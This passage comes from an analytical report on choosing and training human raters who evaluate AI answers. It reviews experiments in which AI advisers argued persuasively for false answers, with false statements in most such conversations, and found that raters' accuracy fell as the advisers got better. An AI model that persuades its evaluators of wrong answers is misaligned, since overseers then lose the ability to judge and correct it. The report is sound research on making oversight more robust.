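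*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises this experiment and two from 2024, by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues. Judges were less accurate with one adviser than with two. When the adviser was human, many of the judges' errors happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. A judge who knew the story would have noticed what was missing. Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive advisers weakened the advantage of arguing for the truth. Stronger advisers won more agreement and left judges less accurate, so a rater with no independent knowledge of the answer is likely to become less useful as models improve.

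*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a more recent experiment, which used questions that judges could not already know the answers to. Their accuracy was 51.25% before hearing from one adviser and 48.75% afterwards, which is no better than guessing. Those percentages could come from as few as 80 judgments, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. But the result agrees with Jones and colleagues' finding that people at 50% confidence accepted true and false arguments about equally often. Debate did improve accuracy, and judges who started out less confident gained more from it.

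People with some relevant knowledge can still abandon correct beliefs after hearing a one-sided argument. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about the disease after hearing either one AI adviser or a debate between two. Debate made both groups more accurate, and fewer people abandoned a true answer for a false one. The improvement was largest among people with mainstream views, presumably because they had more correct beliefs to lose and hearing the other side helped them keep those beliefs. A developer who can't find knowledgeable raters might therefore gain more by showing the available raters an opposing argument than by searching for people who are naturally resistant to persuasion.

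These studies mostly compared ways of presenting arguments, so they can't show how much better an expert would do than a novice with the same adviser. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, evaluators who knew Python still accepted nearly half of the trained model's incorrect programs, so experience in the field may not be enough to judge whether a particular program is correct.

### Hiring experts or matching raters to items

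A developer can hire specialists and give them every item in their field, or keep a broader group of raters and send each item to someone who knows the answer. The broader group can cover more items even if each member knows less than a specialist. Suppose a specialist knows the answers to 60% of the items in a field and each of five generalists knows 30%. If what each generalist knows is independent of what the others know, the chance that at least one of them knows a given answer is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

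The calculation has two weaknesses. People share misconceptions, so the generalists' gaps will overlap, and on some questions all five will be wrong. The developer also has to find out which of them knows the answer, and the most confident rater will often be the wrong choice. A better choice is the rater whose confident answers on that topic have most often been right, which the developer can measure with seeded items.

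It also matters when the rater answers. A rater who knows the answer can record it before reading the AI's argument, and the developer can compare it with the response later. Jones and colleagues' estimates give a rough idea of how much this protects. Take two-choice questions on which the rater is 90% confident and the AI argues for the other answer. If the rater's first answer is right in a share k of these cases, keeping it gives an accuracy of k. If the rater listens to the AI and then decides, accuracy is

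0.40k + 0.77(1 − k),

because the rater keeps 40% of correct answers and gives up 77% of wrong ones. The two are equal when k is about 56%. If the first answer is right in 80% of the disagreements, keeping it gives 80% accuracy and listening gives only 47%. If it is right in 30%, listening is much better, at 66% against 30%.

The important figure is therefore how often a rater is right *when the AI disagrees*, which can be much lower than the rater's overall accuracy. Suppose a rater and an AI each answer 90% of two-choice questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, one of them must be right, and each is equally likely to be. If the AI were more accurate than the rater, the rater would be wrong in most disagreements. The developer then needs a rater who knows things the model gets wrong, not just someone who usually knows the topic. The persuasion rates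 in this calculation come mostly from students with no money at stake, so professional raters might keep more of their correct answers.

Matching suits questions with short, definite answers, which a rater can know in advance. It is harder to use for long programs, original proofs or research summaries, because nobody knows whether new work is correct until someone has checked it. Developers need specialists for that work, and should choose them by how well they find errors in similar material rather than by their qualifications or self-reported expertise. Checking also takes patience and a willingness to question an argument that looks finished. Jones and colleagues suggest that this willingness may protect people from persuasion more than subject expertise does.

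## Choosing raters by how they think

A rater who doesn't know whether 221 is prime can still examine the argument that it is. The response in the earlier example tried only 3, 5, 7 and 11, and a careful reader might ask about 13. Some people check arguments like this out of habit, while others rarely do. Psychologists can measure the difference in a few minutes, so it would be easy to screen raters for thinking style. But two studies of need for cognition in conversations with AI had conflicting results, and neither shows that careful thinkers make better raters.

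### Need for cognition and cognitive reflection

Researchers measure need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, by asking people about themselves. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) used a six-item questionnaire in which people rate statements such as "I prefer complex problems over simple ones" from 1 to 5. Agreeing with another statement, "Thinking is not my idea of fun", lowers the score. The total shows how much people say they like thinking, which may differ from how well they think.

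Cognitive reflection is the tendency to check and override a tempting wrong answer, and researchers measure it with short problems. Shane Frederick published the original three-question Cognitive Reflection Test in 2005. Jones and colleagues included a problem of this kind in their quiz, though not to measure the trait. If a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, when is the jar half full? The tempting answer is day 5, but the correct answer is day 9 because the starter doubles on the last day.

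Cognitive reflection is harder to fake than need for cognition because people have to solve a problem, but their scores also depend on arithmetic and on whether they have seen the puzzle before. The test also differs slightly from rating, because its tempting answer comes from a person's own intuition, while a rater has to resist an answer that an AI is arguing for. The sourdough question is poor practice for this because its wrong answer, day 5, is harder to defend than many of the wrong answers raters will see. When Jones and colleagues told GPT-4.5 to argue for day 5, it stopped defending that answer in 54% of conversations.

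### Why careful thinkers can be easier to persuade

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model around 1980. It predicts that people who think a lot about the content of a message, which the model calls elaboration, tend to accept strong arguments and reject weak ones, so they are not necessarily harder to persuade in general. People who elaborate little rely more on cues, such as how confident the speaker sounds or how many reasons the message contains. How much people elaborate depends on their motivation and ability, and need for cognition is one source of motivation.

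The table shows what this could mean for two people, with invented numbers.

| Need for cognition | Accepts strong arguments | Accepts weak arguments | Accepts overall, 80% strong | Accepts overall, 40% strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 65% | 55% | 63% | 59% |
| High | 80% | 30% | 70% | 50% |

With these numbers, the two people accept equally many arguments when 62.5% of them are strong. The careful thinker is easier to persuade than the other person above that share and harder to persuade below it. Two experiments could therefore find opposite effects of careful thinking simply because one used better arguments.

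In this model, a strong argument is one that produces mostly favourable thoughts in people who consider it carefully. A false argument can do that if the reader can't check its facts. Need for cognition is therefore less useful to a developer choosing raters than it would be if strong arguments were always true and weak ones always false.

An argument for a correct answer can also contain mistakes. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, GPT-5 sometimes defended the correct answer about the Earth and the billiard ball with a bad calculation. It put the height of Mount Everest on an Earth shrunk to that size at about 0.15 mm instead of around 0.04 mm. A careful rater who spotted the error might reject a correct answer that a careless rater would approve.

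### Two studies with opposite results

Carrillo and colleagues recruited Italian adults through a survey panel in spring 2025 and asked them to talk to a chatbot once a week for four weeks. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 770 completed all four sessions and passed the quality checks. Each person kept the same topic (climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics) and the same model (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or a model from Mistral) throughout.

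Participants filled in the trait questionnaires before each conversation. They then wrote at least 50 words about their topic, after which they and the model each sent ten messages. The model had a hidden instruction to point out fallacies in the participant's arguments. Later instructions were to keep its replies to about 100 words and not to let the participant change the subject. The interface suggested ways to challenge the model, such as asking whether it was sure. The published instructions did not give the model a side to defend.

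In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) asked participants to rate, after each conversation, how much it had changed their opinion. They analysed these ratings with a machine-learning model and with a regression that allowed for repeated answers from the same person. They report that people with a higher need for cognition said they had changed their opinions more, as did people who trusted AI more and people with certain personality traits.

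Jones and colleagues found the opposite in the first three of their quiz experiments. Participants one standard deviation higher in need for cognition were 3.9 percentage points less likely to end up giving the AI's answer, and their confidence moved 3.6 points less towards it.

The trait was one of ten subscales in a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion. Someone who tests ten unrelated scales has about a 40% chance of finding at least one with p below .05 by luck, so Jones and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. The corrected p-value was .009 for the change in confidence and .054, just above the threshold, for persuader success. No other subscale was significant on either measure after correction. The evidence that keen thinkers were harder to persuade is therefore reasonable but not strong.

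### Explaining the disagreement

Jones and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a conversation, while Carrillo and colleagues asked people how much they thought they had changed. The two Talk2AI ratings could conflict even for one person. One participant whose record appears in the dataset paper rated their opinion change at 50 on the 100-point scale but was still 100% convinced of their initial arguments.

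Most participants who were highly convinced at the start stayed that way over the four weeks. Carrillo and colleagues suggest treating reported opinion change as a sense of having been influenced rather than a direct measure of lasting change. People who enjoy thinking may feel that they have learned something from a good discussion, or may notice small changes in their views that other people overlook.

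Participants who reported a change in their views might have reported the same change without an AI. Neither Talk2AI paper describes a comparison group that wrote about the topic alone or talked about something unrelated. Participants had to put their views into words before the model replied, and that could have led some of them to reconsider. The study can show who reported more change after talking to a chatbot, but not whose views the chatbot changed more.

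It also can't show whether the changes were improvements. Someone who gave up a health myth could report the same amount of change as someone who picked one up, or someone who became more certain of what they already believed. Carrillo and colleagues call the people who reported more change "psychologically susceptible", but if the models mostly had their facts right, some of those people may have been responding sensibly to good arguments.

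The elaboration likelihood model could explain both results if the Talk2AI arguments were better. The Talk2AI models could argue as they normally would, while Jones and colleagues often made theirs defend a falsehood. Across the four quiz experiments, AI advisors used less mathematics and fewer general principles when they argued for a wrong answer than when they argued for the right one. They also made false statements in 94% of conversations when arguing for a wrong answer, compared with 7% when arguing for the right one, so a careful participant had more to object to.

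The Talk2AI arguments had flaws too. An automated classifier found logical fallacies in 14.5% of the models' messages, compared with 17% of the participants' own. These figures are approximate because Carrillo and colleagues translated the messages from Italian before classifying them. More importantly, neither study tested whether need for cognition made people more sensitive to argument quality. The elaboration likelihood model fits both results, but it would have fit the opposite results equally well if the argument quality had also been reversed.

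Another possibility is that the questionnaires measured different parts of the trait. Carrillo and colleagues found that their six items formed two groups. The four positively worded items measure what they call seeking (the drive to take on complex problems), and the two negatively worded items measure diligence (persistence in mental effort). Answers to the seeking items were consistent with one another (a reliability of 0.86, where 1 is perfect), while answers to the diligence items were less so (0.68).

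One diligence item describes preferring a task that "requires little thought" to one that would challenge the person's abilities. Jones and colleagues' questionnaire contains almost the same statement, and all its need-for-cognition items are negatively worded in this way. Carrillo and colleagues don't give separate estimates for the two groups in their main text, but they describe the people who changed most as having "knowledge search cognitive traits", which sounds more like seeking. The two results would be compatible if people who seek out ideas report more change while people who avoid mental effort are easier to persuade.

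The wording of the statements could also explain both results, because some people tend to agree with whatever they read. In Talk2AI, these people would agree with the positive statements, score high on seeking, and perhaps also say that the conversation had changed their opinion. In the quiz experiments, they would agree with the negative statements, score low on need for cognition, and perhaps also agree with the AI.

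This can't be the whole explanation for Jones and colleagues' result. Agreeing with the statements also raised people's scores on nearly all the other subscales, yet none of those predicted persuasion as accurately. Still, a recruiter who uses a need-for-cognition questionnaire should choose one with both kinds of wording and check that people score similarly on the two halves.

The quiz result deserves more weight for rating work because Jones and colleagues observed judgements on questions with known answers. Talk2AI mainly gives reason to doubt that people who enjoy thinking will resist AI in every setting.

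### Need for cognition and discernment

Even if the quiz result is right, it shows only that people with a higher need for cognition resisted the AI more. A good rater also needs discernment, which means being persuaded more by arguments for correct answers than by arguments for wrong ones. Jones and colleagues' estimate averages over both kinds of argument. They report no test of whether need for cognition had a larger effect on arguments for wrong answers, although they did run such a test for confidence.

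Jones and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could run the missing test, but it would probably detect only a large difference between the effects on true and false arguments. The uncorrected p-value for the 3.9-point effect was .005, which implies a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the true and false arguments each supplied half of the data, the difference between the two effects would have a standard error of about 2.8 points. An effect of eight points on false arguments and none on true ones would be clear, but the test could easily miss an effect of six points on false arguments and two on true ones, which a developer would still want to know about.

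Another problem is that participants filled in the questionnaire after the conversations. Those in the feedback conditions had just learned which of their final answers were wrong. Someone the AI had fooled several times might have become less willing to describe themselves as a keen thinker. Persuasion would then have lowered their score, which would make the results weaker evidence that a recruiter can use the score to predict who will be persuaded.

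Other thinking skills may help people recognise bad arguments. Carrillo and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen found that people were better at detecting fallacies if they had better scientific reasoning or were more willing to consider evidence against their own views. People accepted poor arguments more readily when the arguments matched their existing attitudes.

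Detecting fallacies helps a rater, but it isn't enough. The reasoning in a response can be valid even when it starts from an invented fact, and the rater then has to know the subject or look the fact up to find the mistake.

### Intelligence and "cognitive surrender"

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three preregistered experiments in which 1,372 participants tried to solve problems like the sourdough question, using an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. Participants could consult an AI assistant that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and they did so on more than half of the problems. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender."

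In the first experiment in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, access to the AI raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered accuracy by 15 when it was wrong, according to the abstract. PsyPost's news summary, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, puts accuracy at about 46% without the AI, 71% when the AI was right and 31% when it was wrong. People also became more confident when they used the AI, even if they then got the answer wrong.

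Relying on the AI can therefore improve someone's answers while making them less useful as a check on it. If the AI were right 80% of the time, these figures imply an average accuracy of 63%, above the 46% people achieved alone. But many of the extra correct answers would come from the AI, and its mistakes would make people's answers less accurate.

Shaw and Nave report that, across their experiments, people with a lower need for cognition or lower fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) surrendered more often. Their finding supports Jones and colleagues' result over the one from Talk2AI, and it comes from tasks with correct answers.

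PsyPost also reports that people with a higher need for cognition rejected more of the AI's wrong answers. That would show discernment only if they also kept accepting its correct ones. People who like solving puzzles may consult an AI less, so they would avoid its mistakes but also miss out on its help. Raters can't avoid the AI, because their job is to judge its output.

The experiments also don't show that high scorers on the Cognitive Reflection Test make better raters. Shaw and Nave used the test problems as the task, and the traits they linked to surrender were need for cognition, fluid intelligence and trust in AI. To learn whether cognitive reflection itself protects people, a researcher would have to measure it separately and then test how the same people respond to AI arguments on other questions.

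*Self-Esteem and Intelligence Affect Influenceability*, a 1992 meta-analysis by Rhodes and Wood, found that people with lower intelligence also changed their minds more in response to human persuaders. This fits the pattern for fluid intelligence, but it doesn't show whether people moved towards the truth. More intelligent people might have been better at spotting bad arguments or just better at defending what they already believed.

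### Experts who saw advice without an argument

The trait made no detectable difference among doctors. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to judge whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant. After each judgement, the dermatologists saw an AI's rating on the same scale and could change their own. The AI was wrong about five of the lesions.

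Küper and colleagues expected need for cognition to increase reliance on the AI. They cite Waggoner and Kennedy, who found that people with a higher need for cognition were more likely to rely on expert advice. They also cite Brennan and colleagues, who found that analytical thinkers were more likely to change a decision after using an algorithm. Among the dermatologists, need for cognition predicted neither trust in the AI (p = .50) nor how far they moved towards its advice (p = .60).

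Küper and colleagues also examined whether the trait helped doctors follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. They tested only whether it did so by affecting how much doctors trusted the AI, and found no such effect. This test could have missed a benefit among keen thinkers who trusted the AI as much as everyone else but checked its advice more carefully.

The doctors also relied on the AI very little, so there was little reliance to explain. They switched to a correct answer only 10% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, and kept their correct answer 86% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. A sample of 223 has a good chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.2 or more, so the study makes a strong relationship unlikely but doesn't rule out a weak one.

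The AI gave the doctors a number and no argument, so they had no reasoning to examine. The elaboration likelihood model therefore gives little reason to expect need for cognition to have a large effect. It should matter more when raters read a long explanation with steps they can check, which is closer to how chatbots usually answer. None of these studies tested the same people on both kinds of material.

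### What a high score tells a recruiter

Applicants with high need-for-cognition scores are probably slightly harder to persuade in a conversation about a factual question. Suppose an AI persuades the average applicant in 70% of conversations. By Jones and colleagues' estimate, it would succeed in about 66% of conversations with applicants one standard deviation above the mean and 74% with those one standard deviation below. The recruiter can't tell from the score whether the extra resistance is to false arguments, true ones or both.

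Changing raters' working conditions can have a much larger effect. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, where participants got no feedback, AI advisors succeeded in 89% of final conversations, and their track record made no clear difference. In the first, where participants learned the correct answer each time, an advisor that had always been wrong succeeded in only 61%. Raters would have to score about seven standard deviations higher on need for cognition to match that 28-point difference. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since feedback mostly taught people to distrust a particular advisor, but it shows how little selecting raters by questionnaire could achieve alone.

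Paying raters for accuracy might make the trait matter less. The elaboration likelihood model allows for other reasons to think hard, and Jones and colleagues' participants earned nothing extra for correct answers. Raters who earn a bonus may read carefully whether they enjoy it or not. But when Shaw and Nave paid people for each correct answer and gave them feedback, wrong AI answers still lowered their accuracy, so bonuses are unlikely to solve the problem.

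Hiring would also change how people fill in the questionnaire. Research participants have little reason to exaggerate how much they like complex problems. Applicants have a reason to, and they can easily see which answers an employer wants. Cognitive reflection problems are harder to fake, provided that the recruiter writes new ones and stops applicants from asking a chatbot. But none of these studies tested whether a high score on them predicts resistance to an AI's arguments, let alone discernment.

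The recruiter could reasonably use either measure to choose between applicants who seem equally good, especially for work that involves long arguments and allows time to check them. Neither measure justifies rejecting someone who has already shown they can find errors in an AI's answers.

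## Choosing raters by trust in AI and personality

A recruiter could also ask applicants how much they trust AI, since people who expect its answers to be right have less reason to check them. In the Talk2AI study of weekly conversations with chatbots, trust predicted reported opinion change better than any other trait. But trust had no clear effect on persuasion in a randomised experiment, and people's trust in a particular AI can change within a few conversations. Developers would probably gain more by showing raters their mistakes than by hiring people who start out distrustful.

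### Trusting AI and relying on it

Researchers usually measure trust in AI by asking people about it. The Talk2AI participants rated eight statements from 1 to 5 on the Trust in Large Language Models Inventory. A high score means someone feels comfortable with AI assistants and tends to treat their answers as dependable. Reliance is what people do, such as adopting an AI's answer in place of their own, and it can differ from the trust they report. People may accept an answer that fits their existing beliefs even if they distrust AI in general, or reject an answer they know is wrong even if they trust it.

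*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested whether making people less trusting would also make them rely on AI less. In two experiments with 603 and 620 American adults, most participants read a misleading article, written mostly by ChatGPT, in favour of "trickle-down" economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. Some participants first read a warning that AI can repeat human biases and invent facts. After the article, participants rated seven statements about the policy, to measure how far they relied on what they had read, and eight about trust, such as "I trust AI-generated content."

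Judging from the published test statistics, the warning lowered trust by about 0.4 standard deviations in each experiment, but reliance by only about 0.1 in the first and 0.25 in the second. Neither drop in reliance was statistically significant. Spearing and colleagues suggest that the warned participants had become more suspicious but didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with the arguments. A distrustful rater could likewise fail to see what is wrong with a response on an unfamiliar subject.

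These results don't show that trust is irrelevant, though. Each group contained about 100 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations but not a much smaller one. Even if trust mattered a lot, with each standard deviation of trust raising reliance by half a standard deviation, the warning would have lowered reliance by only about 0.2 standard deviations. The experiments would probably have missed an effect that small.

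### Trust and personality in Talk2AI

Carrillo and colleagues started with 58 pieces of information about each person and conversation, and identified which most influenced their machine-learning model's predictions of reported opinion change. Trust in AI had the most influence. The information also included the Big Five personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. People who were more agreeable or extraverted reported more change, but these traits influenced the predictions less than trust did.

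The main article ranks the traits but doesn't give the points of opinion change associated with each, so a recruiter can't tell how much hiring less trusting people would help. The overall figures suggest that questionnaires have limited value. In a regression, all the traits and conversation features together explained 17% of the variation in reported change. Adding a term for each participant's typical answer raised this to 55%. People therefore differed consistently over the four weeks, but the questionnaires didn't capture most of that difference.

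Even the part of reported opinion change that trust explained may not be persuasion. Participants rated both their own trust and their own opinion change, so anyone who tends to choose high numbers would score high on both. Agreeable people might report a change of mind partly out of politeness. Trust also predicted how human the chatbot seemed, which suggests that trusting people may have enjoyed the conversations more. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire again before each session, so a conversation that changed someone's mind one week could have raised their trust score the next.

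### A randomised test of trust

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, avoided these problems by recording people's positions and comparing randomly assigned conversations. Their 1,523 American participants each supported or opposed four policy proposals, on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Before each decision, software randomly determined whether the participant would talk to an AI for three minutes and which side the AI would lean towards. In some conditions, the researchers instructed the model to argue for its side. In others, they gave no such instruction and relied on the leaning it had shown in earlier tests.

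Models steered by an instruction shifted people's positions by over 10 percentage points more than unsteered models, which had no detectable effect. Before collecting these data, the team registered five traits as possible moderators, which are traits that change the size of an effect. None was a statistically significant moderator after correction for the number of tests.

Aldahoul and colleagues measured persuasion as an odds ratio. The odds of taking the conservative side were about 3.3 times as high after a steered model argued for it as after one argued for the liberal side. The table shows how much a one-standard-deviation increase in each trait multiplied this kind of ratio. A value of 1 means the trait made no difference. The brackets show the 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

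| Trait | Steered conversations | Unsteered conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 1.20 (0.93–1.55) | 0.97 (0.81–1.17) |
| Familiarity with AI | 0.94 (0.69–1.27) | 0.99 (0.79–1.24) |
| Belief that AI is neutral | 1.26 (0.98–1.63) | 0.83 (0.69–0.99) |
| Interest in politics | 0.76 (0.58–1.00) | 1.23 (1.01–1.49) |
| Breadth of news use | 0.89 (0.69–1.15) | 1.08 (0.90–1.29) |

The steered conversations matter more here, because a trait can hardly change the amount of persuasion where there is none. In those conversations, the estimate for trust agrees with Talk2AI. Someone one standard deviation more trusting than average would have a persuasion ratio of about 4.0 instead of 3.3. But the interval runs from 3.1 to 5.1, so trust might make no difference or quite a large one.

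The width of the same interval implies a standard error of 0.13 on a logarithmic scale. An effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero to have an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance, so the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect was a multiplier of about 1.44. That would raise the ratio from 3.3 to 4.8, or the shift in people's positions from roughly 10 percentage points to 13. Correcting for six tests (the five traits and political party) could raise the necessary multiplier to almost 1.6. The experiment is therefore good evidence that trust isn't the main difference between persuadable and resistant people, but it could easily have missed a difference of one or two percentage points.

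Combining the steered and unsteered conversations gives a more precise estimate for trust, 1.04, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.20. The estimate is close to 1, which would mean no effect, but the interval extends to 1.20. Because the average persuasion ratio in the combined data was only 1.48, multiplying it by 1.20 would be a substantial change.

Two of the traits changed direction between conditions. People who believed that AI is neutral moved more in steered conversations and less in unsteered ones, while people interested in politics did the opposite. Aldahoul and colleagues treat these results as noise. They may be right, although a rough calculation that treats the two conditions as independent gives a p-value of about .01 or less for each reversal. Striking comparisons can turn up by chance among many estimates, so the reversals need to be replicated before they mean much. A recruiter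 couldn't use them anyway, because a screen that helped with one model might backfire with another.

Political party was the only characteristic that remained significant after the correction. People moved about six percentage points less when a model argued against their own party, which contradicted both the team's prediction and its pilot study. This effect depends on how an argument matches a person's politics, so party doesn't identify people who would resist AI persuasion in general.

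Because policy proposals have no correct answer, the experiment can't show whether less trusting people judge better. Shaw and Nave let participants consult an AI while solving puzzles, and found that people with more trust in AI were more likely to adopt its answers with little scrutiny. Trust may matter more when an AI offers a definite answer to a factual question than when it discusses a policy people already have views on.

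### Knowledge and experience of AI

People who know AI well might be harder to persuade because they have seen it make mistakes. In *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that knowing about AI and having used it were associated with opposite results. They asked 813 people in China to chat with the language model DeepSeek-V3 about genetically modified foods. On a seven-point scale, the average attitude towards these foods rose from 3.8 before the chat to 4.6 afterwards. Everyone talked to the chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how much attitudes would have changed without it.

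Participants had also rated their own knowledge of AI and experience using it. Among the 556 who saw the foods as risky, attitudes improved by 0.17 points more for each extra point of knowledge (p = .042) and by 0.22 points less for each extra point of experience (p = .007). Xi and colleagues suggest that understanding AI makes people more willing to trust it, while frequent use makes them notice its failures.

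People's initial attitudes are a simpler explanation. The table shows how each point of knowledge or experience related to attitudes before the chat and to the change afterwards.

| Participants | Trait | Difference before the chat | Difference in later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the foods as risky (556) | AI knowledge | −0.52 | +0.17 |
| Saw the foods as risky (556) | AI experience | +0.64 | −0.22 |
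| Saw less risk (257) | AI knowledge | +0.29 | −0.11 |
| Saw less risk (257) | AI experience | +0.21 | −0.11 |

In every row, the change is in the opposite direction to the starting difference. Among people who saw the foods as risky, both differences shrank by about a third. This would happen if the chat moved everyone part of the way towards a similar view, or if people who began with high ratings had less room to raise them. Neither explanation requires experienced users to be better at resisting arguments. The changes among the other 257 people were not statistically significant, but they fit the same pattern.

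Even if experience with AI does make people resist persuasion, the experienced users whose views changed less in this study were mostly resisting accurate information. Xi and colleagues traced 88% of the chatbot's factual claims to credible sources, and they note that scientific evidence supports the safety of genetically modified foods. A recruiter who preferred frequent users of AI because of this result might select raters who reject good answers.

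### Age, education and other personality traits

The evidence on the remaining traits is thinner. Talk2AI participants who scored higher on openness stayed more convinced of their initial arguments. The openness questions were about creativity, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that someone is willing to reconsider an opinion. Carrillo and colleagues don't list conscientiousness or neuroticism among the traits of people who reported the most change. Their questionnaire had only ten items for all five traits, so each score is very noisy and could hide a modest relationship.

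Age was not an important predictor of reported opinion change in Talk2AI, although older people were more convinced of their own arguments and found the chatbots more human. Xi and colleagues estimated how age and education related to people's views of genetically modified foods, both before and after the chat, but didn't test whether the chat persuaded any of these groups more than the others. Someone 20 years older was about 0.26 points less favourable on the seven-point scale. Compared with people with an undergraduate degree, those with a postgraduate degree were 0.15 points more favourable (p = .063) and those without a university education were 0.10 points less favourable (p = .42).

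Aldahoul and colleagues likewise adjusted their results for age and education but did not test whether either changed the effect of a conversation. These experiments therefore give a recruiter no reason to select raters by age or education as a defence against persuasion.

### How trust changes with feedback

An accurate measure of trust at recruitment would help only if raters kept the same level of trust once they started work. Carrillo and colleagues checked that their questionnaire measured the same thing each week, but individuals' scores could still have changed. They also cite research by Kahr and colleagues in which people's earlier trust in an AI's advice shaped their later trust, which suggests some stability. But Spearing and colleagues lowered trust noticeably with a 174-word warning. An applicant's score might therefore depend partly on what they have recently read about AI.

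In their quiz experiments, Jones and colleagues observed people changing how much they relied on an AI advisor. The table shows how often the advisor persuaded participants in the first experiment, where they learned the correct answer after each conversation. It covers only questions where the advisor disagreed with the participant.

| Advisor's record in the first four conversations | Success in first conversation | Success in fourth conversation |
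|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% |
| Right half the time | 77% | 54% |
| Always wrong | 56% | 35% |

Each percentage comes from about 20 people, so the figures are uncertain. The advisors had no track record in the first conversation, so the differences there probably reflect chance and the somewhat greater appeal of true arguments. After that, people became more willing to follow an advisor that kept being right and less willing to follow one that made mistakes. The always-wrong advisor did better again in the final conversation, at 61%, because it covered a question the participant had been unsure about.

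When participants didn't learn the correct answers, advisors that had always been wrong were no less persuasive than those that had always been right. Jones and colleagues report that, overall, people without feedback followed a consistently wrong AI 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38% of the time. With feedback, the figures were 21% and 67%. People apparently started out trusting the AI, and even after four conversations full of false arguments they needed someone else to tell them that it was wrong.

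Participants' ratings of their advisor only partly reflected how accurate it had been. At the end of the first experiment, they rated on a seven-point scale how likely they would be to follow the advisor in a real situation. The advisor that was always right averaged 4.1, and the one that was always wrong averaged 2.5. The advisor that was right half the time averaged 3.9, although on two-choice questions its advice was no better than a coin toss. Participants noticed that it made more mistakes, but this hardly affected their willingness to follow it.

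Feedback can also make people too trusting. In the final conversation with 24 participants, the advisor that had given four correct answers argued for a false one, and it persuaded 23 of them. The advisor with a mixed record persuaded 15 of 21 people of a false answer and, judging from the group totals, 20 of 23 of a true one. People may have checked arguments more carefully when the advisor's record gave them no reason to rely on it, but the groups were small, and the difference was not significant in Jones and colleagues' test.

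If most AI outputs in a rating project are correct, raters who get feedback on ordinary work would learn that the model is usually right. They could then become less likely to notice the occasional persuasive mistake.

### Screening applicants or giving raters feedback

The best argument for screening by trust comes from *Bias in the Loop*, in which annotators who liked AI less were more accurate at correcting its suggestions. That task resembles rating more than a conversation about taxes or genetically modified foods does. But these annotators may have done better simply because they rejected more suggestions, and their advantage could disappear when the suggestions are mostly right.

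Distrust probably makes raters stricter about every argument without helping them tell true ones from false ones. Since a developer can adjust strictness after hiring, it makes little sense to turn away good applicants because they start out too strict or too lenient. The likely gain is also small. If the estimate from Aldahoul and colleagues' steered conversations is right, hiring people one standard deviation less trusting would reduce the shift in their positions from about 10 percentage points to about 9. Applicants to an AI company may also overstate their trust in AI because they guess that the company wants people who trust it.

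Extreme answers might still be useful, such as that AI is never wrong or that nobody should believe anything it produces. Neither answer proves that a person judges badly, but a recruiter could give anyone who answers this way a few rating tasks to see whether they act on that belief.

There is better evidence for giving raters feedback while they work. A developer can mix seeded items into ordinary tasks and tell raters the correct answer soon after each judgement. As in a selection test, these items should include both persuasive wrong answers and surprising correct ones. If wrong answers are much more common among them than in ordinary work, raters may become stricter than the developer wants. Telling raters roughly how often the model is wrong in ordinary work could limit this.

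The feedback should also explain the mistake. In Spearing and colleagues' second experiment, some participants read the misleading article and then a correction, which said that the article's evidence was largely incorrect and described criticisms of the theory. The correction reduced their reliance on the article by about 0.36 standard deviations. Participants who had read both the earlier warning and the correction relied on the article least, and their answers did not differ significantly from those of people who had never seen it. Because the correction was about the same article, the experiment doesn't show that people would recognise a similar trick in another one.

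Jones and colleagues' participants likewise learned which advisor to doubt rather than how to judge its arguments, so feedback on a few items can't replace knowledge of the subject. Feedback also has to continue when the developer updates the model, because raters who have learned that one version is usually right may keep trusting the next, even if its mistakes are different and its arguments for them are more convincing.

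## Testing raters directly for susceptibility

Questionnaires about thinking style, trust and personality only weakly predict who will resist an AI's arguments. A developer could instead show applicants some of those arguments and see how they respond. This works only if susceptibility is stable, so that someone who falls for false arguments in the test is more likely than other raters to fall for different ones later. The evidence that it is stable is incomplete, and measuring individuals accurately takes many more questions than most persuasion experiments have used.

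### Whether susceptibility is a stable trait

The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) that people differ little in how much new information persuades them. Drawing on survey experiments about political issues, he concludes that it moves people with very different backgrounds and politics in the same direction and by similar, small amounts, so the groups still disagree afterwards.

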